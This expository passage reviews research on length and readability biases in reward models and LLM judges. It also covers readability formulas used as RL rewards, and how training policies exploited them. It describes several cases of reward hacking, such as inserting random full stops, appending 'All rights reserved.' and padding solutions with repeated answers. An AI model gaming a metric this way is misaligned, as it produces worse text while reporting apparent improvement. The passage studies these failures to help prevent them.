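Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual preference pairs during training. After each pass through the data, they recorded the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, which they call the model's confidence. They averaged this over all passes except the first, grouped the pairs by their average, and calculated how often the longer response was the chosen one in each group.

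Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward models barely distinguished the two responses even after repeated training on them. The preferred response was usually the longer one when confidence was high and the shorter one when confidence was strongly negative, meaning the model confidently picked the wrong response. The relationship between confidence and the difference in length was nearly linear and was clearest on WebGPT.

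This suggested that the model might be learning to rely on length from a minority of easy pairs in which the longer response wins. To test this, the researchers retrained on the low-confidence pairs, roughly half of the total. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, so easy pairs can explain only part of the correlation.

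The researchers had more success when they added pairs that ranked a rejected response to the question above a preferred response to a different question. Length is little help in judging such pairs, so the reward model has to learn relevance. The correlations with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. So the original reward models had relied on length more than their accuracy required.

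These results are from 2023, and newer reward models can behave differently. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and wordy correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model gave the wordy answers higher scores, while some leading recent ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Human preference data still favours longer responses. In a test cited by *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an LLM that chose responses by a principle favouring length matched 57.1% of human choices on the voting site Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a collection of ratings by people from 38 countries.

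### General rules for new pairs, memorised exceptions for old ones

If a reward model learns that longer is better, it still has to lower its loss on the training pairs where the shorter response won. One way is to memorise them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data. Each pair was part of the training data for 20 of the models and new to the other five. Its memorisation score is

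$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{held out}\big].$$

For example, if models trained on the pair give the chosen response a 90% chance of winning and models not trained on it give 30%, the score is 0.6. A score near zero means training on the pair made little difference.

They did this for PRISM and for Community Alignment, a larger dataset in which one language model wrote all the responses. They then predicted the scores from 84 features of each response and information about the users and datasets. One group of features, which they call complexity, includes length, words per sentence, syllables per word and the type-token ratio. On both datasets, this group mattered about twice as much for held-out pairs as for pairs in training. The reward models tended to get a pair right without having seen it when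 the chosen response was longer or more complex, but tended to need training on that pair when the chosen response was shorter or simpler. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had very short chosen responses, some of a single word.

The two inputs to the Flesch-Kincaid formula, syllables per word and words per sentence, had different effects on memorisation in PRISM. The more syllables per word the chosen response had compared with the rejected one, the less the reward model had to memorise the pair. The correlation between this difference and its estimated effect on memorisation was −0.96. The correlation for words per sentence was only −0.07, so longer sentences had no consistent effect. This is some evidence that reward models treat long words, but not long sentences, as a sign of quality.

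This evidence is weak, though. The features are associated with memorisation but may not cause it, and people who write long words may also write better answers. In the published tables, the complexity features alone explain 1% or less of the variation in memorisation. This is hard to reconcile with their importance in the combined analysis, which explains 39% on PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one, so their models probably memorised more than a developer's would. The models had only 1 billion parameters, but a check with 3 billion gave similar results.

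Some of the patterns the reward models learned were specific to how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, 21 chat models wrote the opening responses, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chat model had written the response. The reward models could distinguish the chat models' styles without being given their names. They gave high scores to responses from generally popular chat models, even in pairs where the user had preferred the other answer.

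In Community Alignment, the reward models were poor at predicting the choices of users with at most a secondary education, unless they had been trained on data from those users. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment. Their English and their topics did not differ noticeably from other users', so Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models had picked up some trace of the recruitment. But education and recruitment round coincide almost completely, so their effects cannot be separated in these data.

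### Overused words and the raters who may prefer them

Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether human raters are responsible. They gave the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. Only Instruct had been trained on human preferences. It used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Instruct also had other training that Base lacked, so this comparison cannot show that preferences caused the difference.

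To test directly whether raters prefer the words Instruct favours, Juzek and Ward had it write many abstracts of about 100 words from the same notes. They removed any that contained notorious words like "delve", then paired abstracts containing many of the favoured words with abstracts containing few. They used raters from Africa and Southeast Asia to resemble the workers technology companies often hire for this task. After exclusions for careless or hurried reading, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of these words.

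A preference this small could matter in training, as it does with length, but it may not exist. The main statistical test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0% rather than from 50%, which would mean no preference. Using its published figures, we calculate that the true value could plausibly be between 49.3% and 55.5%.

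The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. The word showed the largest increase from Base to Instruct, yet raters chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% otherwise. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to readers. If so, people may now dislike a word that earlier raters rewarded, but the experiment did not test this.

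Even a firm preference among raters could have several explanations. They might be younger than the chatbot's critics or speak a different variety of English. They might also be skimming unfamiliar text and themselves using certain words as a proxy for quality.

### What the starting model brings

Researchers can isolate the influence of the starting model by training two different starting models on the same preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with the chat versions of two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2. They then had each resulting reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

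The Llama reward model gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma reward model to words about relationships, such as "love". The gap between them narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through 77,000 pairs. On another dataset, training on roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. The original language models differed in the same way, even before their chat training, so the reward models most likely inherited the difference.

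This experiment concerned values, not surface features. But Christian and colleagues also compared how likely the two chat models were to begin their answer to the same question with each token. They ranked the tokens by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. "Freedom" came first, as the token that most distinguished Llama. "Love" was second to last. In last place, and so most characteristic of Gemma, were the two asterisks that open a bold phrase. The models that developers turn into scorers can therefore differ in their formatting habits from the start. Whether the reward models also inherited a preference for bold text is a separate question, which the study did not examine.

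A model can also favour longer text without having been trained as a scorer. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a Qwen model that answers questions about images. On 200 questions with a short correct option and a long wrong one, the model's internal computations began to favour the long option at layer 14, about ten layers before it typically settled on an answer. But this model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the preference may not come from its original training on text.

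### Length in a judge's activations

LLM judges usually are not trained on a particular set of preference pairs, so their biases are harder to trace to data. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these biases in the judges' activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next.

A small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, first scored 4,500 answers from 1 to 10, along with edited versions. In one example, padding lengthens an answer from 28 words to 44 without adding anything, and trimming shortens it to 19. Across all the answers, padding raised the average score from 5.84 to 6.00 and trimming lowered it to 5.24. Graduate students who compared 250 edited answers with the originals rated the edited versions' overall quality at 2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 means equal. The published ratings do not separate padded from trimmed answers, so the students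 may have rated the trimmed ones slightly lower.

Xu and colleagues made six other kinds of edit, such as adding a note that most reviewers had liked or disliked the answer. For each edit, they subtracted the judge's activations for the original answer from those for the edited one. The result is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Edits of the same kind tended to move the activations in similar directions, and different kinds became easier to tell apart in later layers. By layer 25, the shifts from each kind of edit occupied about three to five dimensions.

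A direction like this could be a by-product of reading the edited text, with no influence on the score. To check, the researchers changed the activations $h$ at one layer while the judge was scoring:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction for one kind of edit and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the direction for an unfavourable edit lowered the scores of unedited answers, and subtracting it brought the scores of edited answers back to near their original level. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different kind of edit had about half the effect of the matching direction, so the biases seem partly shared.

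The evidence is weaker for length than for the other biases. The researchers steered the judge on only three kinds of edit, and they name only two when reporting the steering strengths: notes from reviewers and claims about how carefully an answer was revised. They also estimated the directions only from cases where the score moved by at least two points, whereas trimming moved it by 0.6 on average. The directions may therefore describe unusually strong reactions.

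Finding a bias in the activations also doesn't show how it got there. The judges were finished models, so the directions could have come from pretraining or from later training on preferences. Repeating the analysis on earlier versions of the same model would help distinguish the two.

### Telling the sources apart

A dataset can favour longer responses even when no raters compared them. RLCD's labels came from the instructions given to the model, yet it favours longer responses the most of the three datasets, probably because the model writes less when told to be unhelpful.

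In datasets with human labels, it is much harder to separate the raters' taste from the content of the responses. WebGPT's raters may have liked length, or the longer answers may have been better. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to compare versions of the same answer, people chose the longer one only about a third of the time. This suggests that people don't generally like extra length for its own sake, and that longer answers win in ordinary data partly because they contain more. But the raters and texts were different from WebGPT's, and the raters often disagreed with one another.

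The clearest evidence that the training data matter comes from balancing them so that longer responses are no longer favored. On WebGPT and Stack, balancing removed the correlation with length even though the starting model, Llama, stayed the same. Llama's existing tendencies were therefore not enough to produce the correlation by themselves.

On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 after balancing, which could have come from the starting model or from other features of the data. For example, a reward model might learn to prefer direct replies to evasive ones. If the direct replies it later scores are also longer, its rewards will correlate with length even though it gives length no weight. Padding a reply would not change this model's score, but it would raise the score from a model that had learned or inherited a preference for length itself.

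Running that test on reward models with different starting models would also show how much each starting model contributes. Christian and colleagues have published reward models trained from Llama and Gemma on the same preference pairs. If the Llama and Gemma versions gave different bonuses to the same padding, the difference would have to come from the starting models, because the raters and responses were the same.

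## Readability formulas used as targets for text-generating systems

A readability formula is explicit, so its failures as a target are easier to trace than a reward model's. Most of the evidence on systems that write to such a formula comes from text simplification, which is rewriting a text so that more people can understand it while keeping as much of the content as possible. Researchers have used the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (FKGL) to compare finished simplification systems and as part of the reward in training.

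### Full stops at random

Tanprasert and Kauchak used six simple programs to edit the output of five systems that had simplified news articles. One program inserted a full stop at a random place in a sentence, and another inserted the word "the". A third replaced a random word with a full stop, a fourth replaced a random word with "the", and a fifth replaced the longest word with "the". The last both added a full stop and replaced the longest word. They applied each edit to between 10% and 100% of the sentences and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

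They also calculated BLEU and SARI, two standard measures that compare a system's output with a person's simplification of the same text. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words in the output also occur in the person's version. SARI also uses the original text, and gives a higher score when the system adds, keeps and deletes the same words as the person. The table shows the results for the Dress-Ls system when the edits changed every sentence. Lower is better for FKGL, and higher is better for the other two.

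| Edit | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Add "the" | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Add a full stop | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Add a full stop and replace longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

The formula explains these numbers almost exactly. Dress-Ls wrote 14.4 words per sentence and 1.284 syllables per word. The published scores fit a program that rounds words per sentence down to a whole number, which gives

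$$0.39 \times 14 + 11.8 \times 1.284 - 15.59 = 5.02.$$

Inserting a full stop into every sentence doubles the number of sentences and cuts the average length to 7 words, which lowers the score by 2.7 grades. The scores also suggest that the program counted each stray full stop as a word with few or no syllables. That would lower the average to about 1.21 syllables per word and account for the remaining 0.9 grades. Replacing the longest words lowers the syllable average further, to about 1.10. Adding "the" raises the score because the longer sentence raises it more than the short word lowers it.

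Much smaller changes can decide a comparison between systems. Dress-Ls originally had the best BLEU and SARI scores, but a system called Hybrid had a better FKGL, 4.78. Adding a random full stop to 10% of Dress-Ls's sentences lowered its FKGL to 4.54, which made it the best system on all three measures.

BLEU and SARI are poor at detecting these edits. For BLEU, adding a full stop breaks up some of the longer matching sequences, so the share of four-word sequences that match falls from 13.8% to 10.0%, but the share of single words that match falls only from 45.9% to 43.0%. SARI partly depends on which words the system deleted, and adding a full stop deletes nothing. Inserting "the" hardly changes SARI, because it improves the match for single added words, as the human-written version often contains a "the" too, but worsens the match for longer sequences. Tanprasert and Kauchak warn that these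 edits were aimed at FKGL, so the results don't show that BLEU and SARI would withstand edits aimed at them.

A developer is unlikely to add full stops at random, but any system that tends to split sentences gets the same advantage. Tanprasert and Kauchak therefore recommend reporting words per sentence, syllables per word and the share of sentences split, instead of FKGL. These figures explain Hybrid's good score. It wrote the shortest sentences of the five systems, averaging 12.4 words, but never split one, so it must have shortened them by deleting words. People tend to notice such losses. In the ratings of simplified sentences that Cardon and Doğruöz analysed, preservation of meaning was rated lower when a system had cut more words (a correlation of −0.39).

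### A target drop and a multiplied reward

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to game a readability formula without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) designed a reward to prevent this and used it to train GPT-2, an early language model, to simplify news paragraphs.

Their first safeguard is to reward a particular drop in FKGL instead of the largest possible one. If $d$ is the drop that the policy achieves and $t$ is the target, the score is

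$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|d - t|}{t}\right).$$

At first they set the target at four grades for every paragraph. They then looked at 40,000 pairs of original and simplified paragraphs from Newsela, a project in which educators rewrite news for different school grades, and found that harder originals dropped further. For originals between grades 4 and 12, they settled on a target of half the original grade minus 1.9. A tenth-grade paragraph should therefore drop by 3.1 grades. A drop of 1.55 or 4.65 gets half marks, and a drop of 6.2 or more gets nothing. The school publisher's edit to the sentence about the burned tree would also get nothing, because it lowered the grade by 4.9 when the target was 2.2. (The formula above follows the paper's description. The pseudocode printed beside it would give full marks for any drop, which is probably a slip.)

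The policy is also scored on word frequency, fluency and content. The word frequency score compares how common the inserted and deleted words are, again with a target. For fluency, a language model checks that the new text is about as probable as the original, and a second model is trained alongside the policy to tell its paragraphs from real ones. Laban and colleagues added this second model because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed one, for example by changing capital letters. The content score is based on how well another model can use the simplified text to fill in about 40% of the words of the original.

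The reward is the product of all these scores, so a fluency score of zero makes the whole reward zero. If the scores were averaged, a policy could make up for gibberish with an excellent grade level. Two "guardrails" also set the reward to zero, one if the new text is less than 0.6 times or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, and the other if it names a person, place or organisation that the original doesn't mention.

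Laban and colleagues tested whether each part of the reward was necessary by training versions without it. The version without the fluency score began a report about a Mars rover with "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". It had learned to insert full stops at random, even though the reward still included a grade-level target and a content score. The version without the content score wrote mostly proper sentences but left out facts, including the name of the planet.

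The full version still did better on FKGL, the formula in its reward, than on Lexile, a commercial readability measure that was not part of the reward. It lowered the FKGL of all 500 test paragraphs, while the Newsela writers lowered it in 87%. It improved the Lexile score of 72% of paragraphs, and the Newsela writers improved it in 79%. The model also filled in 64% of the original's missing words when given the full version's texts, compared with 75% when given the Newsela versions.

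### Limiting the reward for short sentences

In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public. At first, the only reward was the Automated Readability Index (ARI), a formula that resembles FKGL but counts characters per word instead of syllables. The model learned shortcuts, and its rewrites often collapsed into very short summaries, some only one sentence long.

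They then split the formula into its two parts and rewarded each separately. The reward for words depends on how often they occur in Wikipedia, so "big" earns more than "colossal". They gave sentence length a much smaller weight than it has in ARI. They reasoned that the model had already learned to shorten sentences in an earlier stage of training and needed a reward for replacing technical terms.

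| Training | ARI | FKGL | Words per sentence | Word frequency (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Rewarded with ARI | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Separate rewards, lowest weight on sentence length | 13.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Separate rewards, highest reported weight | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

The second and fourth rows have nearly the same ARI, but the policies reached it in different ways. The policy that used ARI as its reward shortened its sentences and hardly changed how common its words were. The other shortened its sentences less and used words about 1.6 times as frequent as before. Wang, Sterman and colleagues describe the result as a high-school reading level, but that depends on the formula, since an FKGL of 14.0 is still at college level.

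Even with the balanced reward, the policies began to end some abstracts with phrases such as "All rights reserved." and "(show more)", which can lower FKGL without making the text easier to read. For example, adding "All rights reserved." to an abstract of 160 words in eight sentences cuts the average sentence length from 20 words to 18.1, which lowers FKGL by about 0.7 of a grade. When the researchers raised the weight on sentence length from 0.2 to 0.5, these endings appeared within a few hundred training steps.

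A KL penalty applied throughout training did not prevent this. Instead, the researchers stopped training early. They watched for warning signs, such as a growing difference between sentences in how common their words were, and kept the version from just before training became unstable. Including that difference in the reward had limited success. Three of the researchers then rated ten rewritten abstracts from each policy and found no invented facts, although they noted that policies trained for too long did invent facts.

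### Combining FKGL with a learned score

In *Keep it Simple*, the checks on fluency and content had not been trained on examples of simplification. Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024), in *Health Text Simplification*, trained a model to recognise good simplification from examples. Nurses rewrote sentences from American web pages about digestive cancers, and a small classifier learned to tell the rewritten sentences from the originals, which it did with 75% accuracy. Its estimate of the probability that a sentence had been simplified became one part of the reward. The other part was

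$$R_{\mathrm{FKGL}} = \sigma\left(\frac{6.5 - \mathrm{FKGL}}{6.5}\right).$$

This function has no target like the one in *Keep it Simple*, because a lower grade always scores higher. But the score rises fairly slowly as the grade falls, from 0.5 at grade 6.5 to only 0.73 at grade 0. The researchers combined the two parts with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.7 and 0.1 is 0.175, while their ordinary mean is 0.4.

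The learned classifier kept the policy closer to the nurses' versions. Llama 3 8B, trained with FKGL and a measure of similarity to the original, reached grade 7.4 but had a SARI of only 20, on a scale of 0 to 100. With the classifier in place of the similarity measure, SARI rose to 55, but the grade was 8.2, slightly above the original sentences' 8.1. The higher grade isn't necessarily a failure, since the nurses' versions averaged 7.7. If those versions are the standard, someone who chose between the two policies by FKGL would have picked the wrong one.

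Three nurse practitioners who had not written any of the simplifications compared 104 sentences from the best-performing policy, a version of Llama 2, with the human-written versions. They judged that both preserved the meaning in 84% of cases. On understandability, they preferred the human version in 22% of cases and the policy's in 11%, and mostly found both acceptable. But the policy had left 91% of the original words unchanged, so it had little chance to lose meaning. GPT-4, prompted to revise its answers until they met limits on FKGL and similarity, edited far more heavily and reached grade 4.8. The nurse practitioners found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 51% of cases and the human version easier in 38%, but for meaning they preferred the human version in 55% of cases and GPT-4's in only 10%.

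### Training runs since 2025

Recent systems usually aim for a reading level instead of minimising it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, trained models to answer patients' questions with the reward

$$r = -\big(\alpha\,|\mathrm{FKGL} - 6| + \beta\rho + \gamma\nu\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of words on a list of 2,058 medical terms, and $\nu$ is 1 for a trivial answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. They used GRPO, a training method in which the policy writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each scores relative to the others. In their best variant, which directs more of the reward to the medical terms, grade levels fell by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%.

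To check whether the answers were still informative, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini use them to answer multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy often fell. A trained model's answer about cholesterol drugs, for instance, named statins but merged the other types into one vague sentence. The readability formula doesn't measure this loss, and the penalty on medical terms encourages it.

The grade level did not always explain the loss of accuracy. When asked for grade 6 and no jargon, Llama 3.1 8B produced health advice at grade 5.2, with 73% accuracy. Training produced almost the same grade, 5.4, but halved the share of medical terms, and accuracy fell to 65%. The same request to Qwen2.5-7B produced advice at grade 3.6, well below the target, with 70% accuracy. Training raised the grade to 5.3 and accuracy to 75%. The target may have helped in this case by penalising text that was too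 simple. There were only about 160 questions of this kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

*Speaking at the Right Level* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2025) used target bands on the Flesch Reading Ease scale to reward replies to health misinformation. The band for replies to people with low health literacy was 80 to 100, and any score well inside a band earned nearly full marks. The reward also included ratings from language models simulating readers. The full system also retrieved evidence. Compared with prompting alone, it reduced Llama 8B's average distance from the target band from 2.7 points to 0.9, but increased Qwen 7B's from 1.7 to 2.1. The simulated readers' ratings hardly changed for either model.

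Other projects reward something more specific than a formula. *Right at My Level* (2026) uses the share of content words that a language learner at a given level should know, along with scores for meaning and coherence. Extra full stops don't affect this share, but deleting a sentence full of difficult words would raise it, so the score for meaning is needed. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) aims for four levels of Flesch Reading Ease. It reports that readability depends on word choice and that combining a word-level reward with a consistency reward works best.

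*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI as the reward because Catalan has no suitable measure that works without human examples for comparison. This removes the incentive to split sentences to improve a grade-level score. But SARI hardly changed when Tanprasert and Kauchak put a full stop in the middle of every sentence, so it would do little to discourage bad splits.

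Surface statistics can also help keep a model's style close to human writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a model to write like experts, using a reward from an LLM. With that reward alone, features such as sentence length, paragraphing and semicolon use drifted away from human writing. Adding simple counts to the reward brought them back towards the human pattern without lowering the LLM's scores. The counts reward typical values instead of extreme ones, so adding full stops would help only until they were as frequent as in human writing.

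### Whether people understood the texts better

Of the training runs described in detail here, *Keep it Simple* has the most direct evidence about readers. Laban and colleagues recruited people online to read news articles of about 200 words and answer five questions on each. Participants had to correct their answers until all were right, so the time they took reflects both reading and understanding. After excluding people who seemed to be guessing, the researchers had 244 results.

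| Version | Average time (seconds) | Attempts | Length relative to original | Speed adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174.0 | 4.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newsela writers | 163.3 | 5.10 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| ACCESS, an earlier system | 188.5 | 6.69 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 trained on Newsela pairs | 161.0 | 4.70 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| *Keep it Simple* | 142.6 | 4.10 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

People finished 18% sooner with the *Keep it Simple* version than with the original, a statistically significant difference, and needed about as many attempts. But that version was 13% shorter. If time were proportional to length, people would have needed 151 seconds for an equally short piece of the original, which reduces the gain to 6%. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because people spend part of the time on the questions, and length correlated only weakly with time (0.09). The simpler language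 therefore likely saved between 6% and 18%, if the sample is large enough to measure the effect.

The Newsela writers' versions were 8% longer than the originals, yet people finished them sooner. Adding an explanation can evidently save readers time, as it did in the revised children's stories of the 1980s, but a reward for brevity would discourage it. A reward for low FKGL could also encourage changes that don't help readers. ACCESS lowered FKGL in at least 86% of the test paragraphs, yet people took 8% longer with its versions than with the originals, though the difference was not statistically significant. Laban and colleagues suspect that clumsy sentences confused readers.

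## Training a language model against a learned scorer

Unlike a readability formula, a reward model has no printed equation that shows its weight on length. We can still calculate how a small weight would affect responses when developers use the reward model to select them or to train a language model, and compare the result with real training runs.

### A small length bonus in best-of-N sampling

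Let the reward for a response be

$$r = q + b\,l,$$

where $q$ is its quality and $l$ its length. Both are in standard units, so among a model's responses to one prompt each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constant $b$ is the length bonus. With $b = 0.5$, one standard deviation of extra length earns as much as half a standard deviation of extra quality. Assume also that quality and length are independent and normally distributed.

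The reward then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+b^2}$. Best-of-N keeps the highest of N rewards, which on average lies $m\sqrt{1+b^2}$ above the mean. Here $m$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Responses with reward $r$ have an average quality of $r/(1+b^2)$ and an average length of $br/(1+b^2)$. The winning response therefore has

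$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[l] = \frac{b\,m}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}.$$

With 16 responses and $b = 0.5$, the winner is 1.58 standard deviations better and 0.79 standard deviations longer than average. A reward model with no length bonus would pick a response 1.77 standard deviations better and of average length, so the bonus reduces the quality gain by about 11%. When $b$ is small, the loss of quality is roughly proportional to $b^2$, but the added length is proportional to $b$. At $b = 0.1$, the bonus reduces the quality gain by only 0.5%, but the winner is still 0.18 standard deviations longer than average. A developer who only checked whether the selected responses were better would hardly notice the bonus.

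The factor $b/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ is also the correlation between reward and length, so the added length is $m$ times that correlation. For the WebGPT reward model, whose correlation was 0.72, best-of-16 should pick answers about 1.27 standard deviations longer than average.

### The same bonus under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take a feature $x$ that is normally distributed in the starting model, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that has weight $w$ in the reward. Its new density is proportional to

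$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{w x}{\lambda}\right).$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of $\mu + w\sigma^2/\lambda$. In standard units, quality rises by $1/\lambda$ and length by $b/\lambda$. The ratio of these shifts is the same as in best-of-N, but their size has no practical limit. Halving $\lambda$ doubles both, whereas going from 16 to 100 samples in best-of-N raises them by only 42%.

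The variance matters as much as the weight. Suppose the starting model's drafts have a standard deviation of 1 in length and 0.5 in quality, and $b$ is still 0.5. Training then raises quality by $0.25/\lambda$ and length by $0.5/\lambda$. Length increases twice as much, although its weight in the reward is half as large, because the drafts vary more in length than in quality.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The reward must be linear, so that the thousandth word earns the same bonus as the tenth, training must find the best policy, and quality and length must be independent. If quality and length instead have correlation $\rho$ in the starting model, length rises by $(b+\rho)/\lambda$ in standard units. When better answers tend to be longer, training against a reward model with no length bonus will still make answers longer, so an increase in length doesn't prove that the reward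 model is biased toward length.

### When longer answers become worse

So far, extra length has been harmless. Now suppose that readers are best served by the starting model's average length and that the true value of a response is $V = q - k l^2$, while the reward model still computes $q + bl$. Under the best policy, the average value changes by

$$\Delta V = \frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{k b^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

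The first term is the gain in quality and the second is the harm from length, which grows faster. With $b = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, lowering the penalty weight to 0.5 raises the value by 1, its maximum gain. Lowering the weight further to 0.25 returns the value to its starting point, although the average reward doubles from 2.5 to 5. The best penalty weight is $2kb^2$, so halving the length bonus lets a developer use a penalty four times weaker before the answers get worse.

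*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that for many combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rises with length, peaks, and then levels off or declines.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the whole argument in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The reward came from a critic, a second network that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. The critic was biased towards short solutions. Among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, its scores had a correlation of −0.43 with length. The researchers added back different amounts of reward for length and trained a policy on each version of the reward, without a KL penalty. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, where the starting model scored 21.2%.

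| Strength of length adjustment | Change in response length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Length moved in the direction the reward favoured, and accuracy rose and then fell in every run. In the run with the strongest adjustment, the extra length included a lot of repetition, and the number of times a solution stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 67.9. Each setting had only one run, and the runs lasted 87 to 257 steps, so the exact figures are uncertain. But an earlier run with the unadjusted score also failed, and it failed faster. Within 100 steps, its solutions were 73% shorter and its accuracy on test problems had fallen by 17 percentage points, while the critic's average score had risen.

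### The PPO experiments of 2023

Singhal and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on length in reinforcement learning. They trained language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm at the time, against reward models they had built for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

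To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If training had only made answers longer, the rewards within a band would not have changed. They divided the average gain within bands by the overall gain to get the share that was not due to length. The last column gives the share predicted by the simple model above, in which length accounts for a fraction $b^2/(1+b^2)$ of the gain, the square of the correlation between reward and length.

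| Dataset | Gain not due to length | With three times the KL penalty | Prediction of the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 15% | 48% |
| RLCD | 27% | 19% | 55% |
| Stack | 53% | 57% | 70% |

The simple model orders the datasets correctly but underestimates the role of length in all three. One likely reason is that writing more raises the reward on almost every prompt, while better content varies by prompt and so is harder to learn. The method of bands may also overstate the role of length. It counts any useful information in the extra words as an effect of length, and on WebGPT and Stack few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. For this reason, the researchers added the runs with a higher penalty. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, which left less reward to gain from length.

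The formula for the KL penalty implies that tripling the penalty should have cut the added length to a third. The added length fell more than that on WebGPT, from 130 tokens to 20, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD, from 35 to 38. The formula is evidently only a rough guide to the direction in which a feature will move and doesn't reliably predict the size of the change.

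Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

It is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, and they set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. A simulated judge of 12 differently prompted OpenAI models compared each method's answers with the starting model's. The table shows how often each method won, with average length in tokens in brackets.

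| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

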